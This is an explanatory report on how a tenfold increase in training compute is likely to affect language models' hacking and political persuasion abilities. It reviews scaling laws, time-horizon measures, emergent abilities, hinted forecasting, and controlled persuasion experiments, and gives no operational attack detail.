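# Scaling Language Models Tenfold: What to Expect for Their Cyber and Persuasion Capabilities

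## What a tenfold larger model means and how its skills are measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can hold a conversation, write software or argue a case. It can also help someone attack a computer system or change what people believe, and both uses now concern governments and researchers. Developers have improved their models largely by training each new one with far more computation than the last. One way to anticipate the near future is therefore to ask how a further tenfold increase in computation would affect both abilities.

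### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It depends mainly on the model's size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and on the amount of text, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used an approximation that is still standard:

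compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists 3.1 × 10²³.

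A tenfold step is a tenfold increase in training compute, or one order of magnitude, from one model to the next. The larger model need not have ten times as many parameters, because the developer can use the extra compute for size, text or both. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so a tenfold step means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget because it was trained on more than four times as much text. The best ratio of tokens to parameters seems to vary with the text. The Chinchilla result is usually read as about 20 tokens per parameter, while *Language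 Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the ratio at 10 to 12 and also finds no clear trend as compute grows.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train GPT-1 in 2018, 1.9 × 10²¹ for GPT-2 a year later, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. Training compute grew by roughly two tenfold steps with each whole number in the name.

### Pre-training, post-training and run time

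Nearly all of that compute went into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model only predicts text. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. It includes fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes an era of pre-training growth from 2018 to 2023 and a shift towards reinforcement learning since then.

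When a new model is both larger and post-trained differently, its better scores alone don't show which change produced them. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use more post-training compute effectively in "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer use a tenth of the pre-training compute and still reach the same performance. By that estimate, the new methods improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

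Running a trained model also takes compute. The amount depends mostly on how much the model reads and writes, and testers usually cap it with a token budget, which limits how much text the model may process in one attempt at a task. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, compared the effects of training compute and run-time compute using OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. He found that a developer typically needed 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more compute at run time. A generous token budget can thus make a model look better trained than it is, so a fair comparison between two models has to give both the same budget.

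Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. In AXRP's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla, of Epoch AI, put the saving at roughly a factor of three a year. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for this progress, so a run with the same FLOP count one year later would count as about three times larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term, but its figures for open models are 6 × parameters × tokens, which is pre-training compute with no adjustment for algorithms.

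### The scaling law for prediction error

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error, or its score on some test, to compute, size or data. The original one concerns prediction error. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error (researchers call it the loss) is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token which actually followed. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that this error falls along a remarkably smooth curve as compute rises:

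error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which is a cut of about 11%. A model with an error of 2.0 gives the right token a probability of about 13.5% on (geometric) average. After one tenfold step, the error falls to 1.78 and the probability rises to just under 17%. A second step brings the total cut in error to about 21%. Halving the error takes six steps, a millionfold increase in compute, which is about the increase from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

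So the improvement is dependable and, measured this way, small. The figure of 11% is also probably too generous for today's models. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent on models that are tiny by current standards, and they expected the curve to flatten at some point, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues built the limit into their formula:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

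Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, but E stays constant because it represents the unpredictability of language. As a model's total error approaches E, each tenfold step removes a smaller share of that error.

The error is also an average over all kinds of text, so an 11% drop does not correspond to a fixed gain on any particular task, such as finding a flaw in a program.

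### How long a tenfold step takes

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold annual growth gives a range of 15 to 20 months. Training costs rise more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, because chips improve, so ten times the compute costs the developer about six times as much. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, a tenfold increase in *effective* compute takes only about ten months.

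The trend covers models that were among the top five by training compute when they were released, and the largest models have not always been the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, because developers focused on post-training. The best available models therefore improved substantially in that period without a full tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI expected growth to return to the old trend, though perhaps not for long. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips.

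All of this depends on numbers that developers mostly don't publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. It reports an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024, and lists training compute among the topics companies are most opaque about. Most figures for recent models are therefore estimates by outsiders.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, explains how Epoch AI estimates training compute. If a developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, Epoch AI uses the formula above. Otherwise, it multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed that real training runs achieve, typically 30 to 50%. If the hardware is also unknown, it can estimate compute from the model's test scores. *Estimation* advises against using those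 estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the argument would be circular.

Epoch AI's compute estimates have wide margins of error. Its "confident" estimates should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, the "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and the "speculative" ones within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. GPT-4's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is speculative, so the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶, a range of about three tenfold steps. In a comparison of two closed models, the uncertainty about their compute can easily exceed the difference being studied. The cleanest studies of scale therefore use models with published sizes and token counts, even though these are rarely the strongest models.

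### Two yardsticks

Researchers measure persuasion with an experiment much like a drug trial. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had British adults talk with a model instructed to persuade them of a political position. A control group had no such conversation. Everyone then rated their agreement with a statement of the position on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, in percentage points. If the control group averages 50 and the people who talked with the model average 60, the effect is 10 points. That effect could come from everyone moving by 10 points or from only one person in five moving by 50.

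Reports of persuasion results often switch between points and percentages. In the same experiments, models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.34 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points. The gain is correctly described as either 2.26 points or 27%, though the percentage sounds much more dramatic.

The measure of technical skill is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, meaning it succeeds on about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes.

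METR arrives at the number in several steps. Its staff assemble a set of tasks that a program can score automatically. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, with some cybersecurity among them. Professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. (For 29% of the tasks in the current set it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's value.) The model then makes repeated attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to its results:

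log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The constant α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half. The calculation does not use the time the model itself takes.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Suppose each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour has odds of 1 to 1 on hour-long tasks. Halving the task length twice would raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, so the model's 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also highlights the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

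Researchers usually report progress on this measure as a doubling time, the number of months in which the horizon of the best models doubles. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, possibly less since 2024. This trend over calendar time reflects everything that improved, including larger models, better post-training and better algorithms, so it does not by itself show how much a tenfold increase in scale contributes.

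Points of agreement can't be converted into minutes of expert time. The persuasion scale stops at 100, so a person who is already at 80 can move up by 20 points at most. People may stop moving well before that. Hackenburg and colleagues cite influential theories of communication that say there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. Time horizons have no natural maximum, but METR's test has a practical limit because its longest tasks take a person about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, think it would be difficult to extend the set to much longer tasks.

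Even on the time-horizon scale, some tenfold increases are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR fits a straight line between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans. They fitted a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

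Percentage gains in time horizon and in persuasive effect are not comparable. If a new model's horizon rises from one hour to two and its persuasive effect rises from 10 points to 12, the first gain is 100% and the second is 20%, but this doesn't mean that its technical skill grew five times as fast as its power to persuade. That is because the doubling depends on how difficulty rises with length in METR's tasks, and the two-point gain depends on how much room people had left to change their minds.

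## Predicting a large model's test scores from smaller ones

The scaling law for prediction error lets a developer estimate how well a model ten times larger will predict text before paying to train it. Assessing hacking or propaganda risks requires forecasting the larger model's scores on particular tasks, which is much harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the link between compute and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. It also warns that scaling laws describe patterns in past data and may break down at untested scales, and that they cover technical measures rather than usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws implied.

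### From prediction error to a test score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage of scoring at which the predictability disappears. They ran five families of open models, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice tests and checked how closely the result for each question followed training compute at every stage.

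Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. The tester then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The model gets a point only if the right option has the highest probability. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the initial probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the all-or-nothing scoring weakened the correlation further.

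Multiple-choice test scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the closest wrong answer 15%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, one would also have to forecast the probability of each wrong answer, which scaling laws don't cover. Still, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis that found test scores moderately predictable from compute.

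The score on a hacking task depends even less directly on next-token probabilities, although the task has no list of options. The model has to write commands, read the results and decide what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times, before anyone can say whether it succeeded.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3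 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better.

One of their examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 failed it, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters later scored much higher than the version with 62 billion, using about ten times the compute. PaLM had none of the major architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

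Wei and colleagues cautioned that the thresholds are not fixed, since better training data might make an ability appear at a smaller scale. They also suspected that scoring could hide gradual progress, because a test that accepts only the exact answer gives no credit for getting closer.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that suspicion into a general explanation. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer needs L correct tokens in a row, then

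accuracy ≈ p^L

As models grow, their probability of getting each token right can rise smoothly while their accuracy on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this idea on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting only exact answers produced the familiar jump, but scoring the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong showed steady improvement with size. Additional test questions showed that even the smallest models were right more often than chance, which earlier tests had been too small to detect.

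"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples of emergent abilities. Two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported there. The researchers even made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

This explanation covers much of the evidence, but probably not all of it. Wei and colleagues had already objected that strict scoring doesn't explain why accuracy on a problem's intermediate steps rises above chance at the point it does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found that performance rose sharply once prediction error fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*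 (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting point. Their results on an addition task fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure, so chance seems to affect whether a model learns the skill in a given training run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats the debate as unresolved.

For attacks on computer systems, the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, because an intruder who completes most of the steps towards a company's data and then gets stuck doesn't have the data. Even if a model improves gradually, the consequences can arrive suddenly.

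### A chain of 32 steps

AISI tests models on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step with the same probability q, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack is q³². The table shows how this chance changes as the failure rate per step halves from row to row.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed before the first failure |
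|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19.4% | 15.3 |
| 97.5% | 44.5% | 21.7 |
| 98.75% | 66.9% | 26.2 |

Raising per-step reliability from 90% to 95% lifts full success from about 3% to about 19%, nearly a sixfold increase, while the average number of completed steps less than doubles. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 70% chance of seeing no successes with the weaker model, but would expect about two with the stronger one. The ability would seem to have appeared suddenly, although the tester could have predicted it from the average number of completed steps.

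The table does not show how much reliability improves with a tenfold increase in compute. A pessimistic assumption is that the negative logarithm of q shrinks by 11% per tenfold increase, the same rate as average prediction error under the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. Reliability would then rise from 90% to 91%, and full success from 3.4% to 5.0%. Reaching 95% reliability would take more than six tenfold increases. The best models have improved at long tasks much faster than that, partly through better post-training. Still, the calculation shows that long chains alone do not guarantee a large jump from the next tenfold increase, because the size of the jump depends on how quickly reliability at hacking steps rises with compute.

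Assuming independence is convenient, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit in a footnote that the assumption is false even for the digits of a sum. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) avoids it by defining q as the chance of success at a step given that all earlier steps succeeded. The formula is then exact, but only if q is the same at every step, which is unlikely in real attacks.

A single hard step can largely determine the success rate. If a model completes each of 31 routine steps 99.9% of the time and the remaining step 5% of the time, it completes just under 5% of attacks. Making it better at the routine steps would barely help. Full success would rise roughly in proportion to its reliability on the hard step, without the steep increase shown in the table.

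Targets also differ in how well they are defended. Suppose every step works on half of all networks, and each step works 80% of the time on the other half. Average reliability is still 90%, but the model completes about 50% of attacks instead of 3%. The formula can therefore badly understate the danger from an attacker who can choose among many targets.

A model that notices a failed step and can retry it once, with the same 90% chance of success, succeeds at 99% of steps and completes 72% of attacks. Retrying takes more run-time compute, which does seem to help with hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, reports higher success rates with larger token budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds the same for some models, especially Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver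 breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Against a real company, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the attack.

### Making a test easier by degrees

If every small model scores zero on a test, there is no trend to extend to a larger one. To get around this, in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave the models hints of varying strength and used the results to predict how a larger model would score without a hint.

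They tried several ways of helping the model. With "truncation", the model sees the opening part of a worked solution, and the hint level H is the fraction it sees. With "masking", it sees the whole solution with random words blanked out, and H is the fraction left visible. With "logit mixing", a stronger teacher model that can see the solution influences the choice of each token, and H sets the teacher's weight. H = 0 is always the original test. To stop models from copying the final answer, they removed it from the solutions they showed.

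Their main testing ground was Delphi, a family of open models built to study scale. It has twelve compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, Delphi models score next to nothing until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scores above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. A stronger hint had much the same effect as more compute, which suggested a single formula for both:

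accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. L and A set the bottom and top of the curve, and F is a floor for models that succeed only by an occasional lucky guess. Fitting the formula to the data gives L, A, F and the three βs. Above the floor, raising H by one unit has the same effect on the score as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in compute. If that ratio were 4, a model shown half the solution would score as well as a model trained with 100 times the compute and shown nothing. To forecast a large model's score, one fits the formula to small models at many hint levels, then enters the large model's compute and sets H to zero.

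Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model from models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve, fitted to the same smaller models' scores without hints, predicted about half the true score, 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. The standard method therefore failed badly even over a tenfold increase in compute, the distance that matters most here, on a test where scores had only just begun to rise.

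They also tried four families of post-trained models on harder tests: AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. Across all families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's forecasts can be too high or too low. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the largest would score close to 100% on AIME, but the actual score was 12%. With hints, the forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

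The 3-point result is less general than it sounds. It relied on a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that was stronger than the small models and shared their tokenizer. A developer at the frontier may have no such teacher for the hardest tests. When the researchers used masking or truncation alone on Delphi to forecast more than one tenfold step ahead, masking gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high, though the average of the two did well. They also had to train extra copies of the small models from different random starting points. With one copy per budget, the average error for logit mixing rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. In the four post-trained families, they measured scale by parameters, not compute. All the large models already existed, so the researchers were testing on past data rather than forecasting unknown results.

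All three tests cover mathematics or academic knowledge rather than hacking or persuasion. The researchers suggest that a hint for an agent could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish from there. That should suit hacking exercises, which have a definite end point. It could also save money, since they estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. When they ranked weak models of nearly equal ability, one hinted attempt per problem was about as informative as five ordinary ones. The method would be harder to adapt to persuasion, because there is no worked solution for changing someone's mind.

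### The range that post-training leaves open

Hinted forecasts work best within a family of models that share a training recipe. Released models rarely do, because developers post-train them in very different ways. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the looser question of how high a score good post-training can reach for a given amount of pre-training compute.

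The researchers gathered results for about 5,000 models, tested about 2,000 more, and fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, which only about one model in fifty should exceed. They avoided the best score because it may come from a fluke or from test questions in the training data. For example, one model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning test, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

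At 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training compute, the upper limit on scores after post-training is 83% for following instructions (IFEval), 54% for the hardest level of a mathematics test (MATH) and 56% for a broad test of knowledge (MMLU-Pro). Models fresh from pre-training are close to this limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, where two models with the same pre-training compute can therefore have very different scores. Models fresh from pre-training also sometimes score lower than others that had less compute, whereas the upper limit rises much more consistently with compute. Pre-training compute is therefore a better predictor of the scores a model could reach after post-training than of its scores before it.

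To see whether the line holds over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it against the next, up to March 2025. On four of the six tests it held well: the share of newer models below the line was within 2 points of the intended 98%. The exceptions were mathematics, where the limit kept rising, and to a lesser extent instruction-following. At a fixed size of 13 billion parameters, the attainable mathematics score went from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest. (Models of the same size also came to read much more text in training, so compute was not constant in that comparison.)

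The later periods lasted only three months each, so "stable" mostly means stable from one quarter to the next. Open models released up to March 2026 also stayed mostly below the old line, except in mathematics. Taking compute into account improved the predictions moderately. The average calibration error was 2.2 points with the S-curve and 3.6 with a flat line that ignored compute.

None of the six tests involves hacking or persuasion. Hacking scores might well behave like mathematics scores, because both tasks benefit from long chains of reasoning, and a program can often check whether the model succeeded, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. If so, the attainable score at a given level of pre-training compute would keep rising, and a forecast based on that compute alone would soon be too low.

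### Cyber scores and training compute

No published study appears to fit scores on hacking tasks directly to training compute. The closest work measures knowledge of security. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from professional certification exams and plotted the scores of open models against their number of parameters. Larger models generally did better, but the spread was wide. Qwen3 14B and Mistral Small 3.1, with 14 and 24 billion parameters, scored close to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Keppler and colleagues credit better training methods, particularly the choice of data. However, the number of parameters only partly determines training compute, and the exam questions test knowledge of security, not the ability to break into a network.

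In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of 38 models on six general tests, using either pre-training compute or release date. Predicting scores directly from each worked about equally well, with typical errors of 12 points for compute and 12.5 for release date. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they had to use release date because developers no longer publish the compute of most frontier models. Their Cybench forecasts, like the trend in time horizons, therefore cannot isolate the effect of a tenfold increase in scale.

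Refusals also complicate prediction. *Beyond Success Rate* found that some recent models, including GPT-5.6, declined so many offensive tasks that refusals could largely determine their scores. A low score may then reflect the developer's safety rules more than the model's skill, and a curve fitted to such scores would reflect both.

A clean study would test a model family like Delphi on a set of hacking tasks. But Delphi's largest model used only about a third of GPT-3's training compute, and models that small would probably fail nearly every realistic task, so researchers would have to give them hints or partial credit to see any trend. Persuasion is easier to study because even a weak model can shift opinions a little. Hackenburg and colleagues have fitted persuasive effect as a function of the logarithm of pre-training compute.

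## Persuasion experiments that vary model size

Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin led two large studies of how model size affects persuasion. People read one short message in the first study and talked with the model in the second. Because developers post-train their models in different ways, the researchers took open models that had only been pre-trained and fine-tuned them all in the same way. The remaining differences in persuasion should then come mostly from scale.

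### Single messages from 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. Twenty-two were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the strongest models then available. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720. Each participant read one message, or none in the control group, and then rated their agreement with one of the positions from 0 to 100.

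The researchers fine-tuned every open model on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples. They could not do this with the two closed models, which they used unmodified.

A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. Larger models did better, along a logarithmic curve:

effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(parameters)

Multiplying the parameters by ten raises their natural logarithm by 2.30, so the curve predicts a gain of 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.3). Multiplying compute by ten may bring a smaller gain. If the developer increases model size and training text in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, the parameters grow only 3.2-fold. That growth adds about 1.45 points, and the extra text may add more.

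The "diminishing returns" in the paper's title are returns per parameter. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in parameters would add the same number of points. Going from 7 to 70 billion would add as many as going from 70 to 700 billion, although the second increase takes ten times as many new parameters.

That may be too high for the largest models. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried other curves, and one that levels off fit best. It predicts that, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would be less than 1 point more persuasive and one with 30 trillion about 1.25 points more persuasive. A power law fitted to the same data allows a gain of perhaps 5 points. The data barely distinguish between the curves. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the rest, the average error was 1.40 for the curve that levels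 off, 1.47 for the logarithmic curve and 1.51 for the power law.

The top of the curve also depends on two models whose sizes are secret, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, as a cautious minimum. Unconfirmed reports put them at around 1.7 trillion, which would strengthen the case for levelling off. Direct comparisons also support levelling off. Neither model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed messages by human writers.

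The gain from size also varies by topic. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), messages about affirmative action had a small effect, and larger models added little to it. For veterans' healthcare, both the effect and the gain from size were much larger.

### Coherence and staying on topic

To find out why larger models were more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the messages' length, vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. None of these reliably predicted persuasion, but a cruder measure called task completion did. A message scored one point for being legible, one for staying on the assigned topic, and one for arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no persuasive effect. The effect rose steeply as the average increased from 2.5 to 3.

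They then added this score to their analysis of model size, which in effect compares larger and smaller models that complete the task equally well. The effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the curve rises mostly because small models become able to write a usable argument as they get larger. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the maximum score, so a larger model could not become more persuasive by improving on it.

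The evidence for that reading is suggestive at best. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they warn that other skills may improve alongside task completion. Size and score rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with only 24 models. Three yes-or-no questions also can't distinguish an adequate argument from an excellent one. A 200-word message gives a strong model little room to use its abilities, because it can't answer objections or find out what the reader already believes.

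### Conversations with identically trained models

For the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 in which British adults had conversations with language models. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political positions. They had 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but most stayed longer. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

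The cleanest test of scale uses ten open models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The researchers fine-tuned all ten on the same 100,000 general conversations, unrelated to persuasion. The table gives the results of the first experiment.

| Model | Pre-training compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 | 1.24 |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 26 | 1.68 |
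| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 58 | 3.07 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 168 | 5.44 |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 336 | 4.89 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 720 | 5.24 |
| Qwen1.5, 32 billion | 768 | 7.35 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | 1,296 | 6.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 6,300 | 7.95 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 36,450 | 8.70 |

In a linear fit against the logarithm of compute, persuasion rises by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25), so the link between scale and persuasion is well established over this range. Still, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters used over four times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and was no more persuasive. Identical fine-tuning does not remove differences in the two families' pre-training data.

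The gain from each tenfold increase in compute may shrink as models grow. Within the Qwen family, the first 23-fold increase in compute added 4.2 points, and the next eightfold increase added 0.8. At the top of the table, Llama's last increase, of almost six times, added 0.75 points, or about 1 point per tenfold step. The margins of error on individual models are too wide to confirm that the gains shrink. A flexible curve predicted left-out models somewhat better than a straight line did, but not significantly so, and the researchers kept the line. They report no adjustment for coherence like the one in the message study, so part of the 1.83 points may come from very small models that could hardly hold a conversation.

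### Models as their developers release them

The second group consists of seven models that their developers post-trained: two Qwen chat models, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. For these models, the estimated gain is only 0.32 points per tenfold step, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. When Hackenburg and colleagues fitted one line to all 17 models, as they had planned in advance, the estimated gain was 1.59 points, with an interval from 1.07 to 2.13.

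The estimate of 0.32 is too imprecise to show that scale stops mattering at the frontier. Its interval includes zero, but it also includes 1.83, the estimate for the identically trained models. A direct test finds a difference of 1.39 points between the two slopes, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72, which barely excludes zero. The 0.32 estimate is also based on only seven models, most of which have undisclosed compute. The researchers used outside estimates of that compute, and random errors in such estimates tend to flatten a fitted line.

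The larger problem is that post-training differs between models along with scale. By the study's estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5.5 times the compute of GPT-4o. Its persuasive effect was 10.51 points, compared with 8.62 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 11.76 for the March 2025 version. The larger model therefore looks clearly more persuasive than the earlier version but less persuasive than the later one. Grok 3, probably the largest of these models, had an effect of 9.05 points.

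The study tested two versions of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 with the same pre-training, one fine-tuned by the researchers and the other by its developer. The persuasive effect was 6.26 points for the first and 8.68 for the second, a larger difference than a tenfold increase in size makes on any of the fitted lines. If developers' post-training makes mid-sized models this much more persuasive, they will score close to the largest models and the slope will look flat, even if scale still helps.

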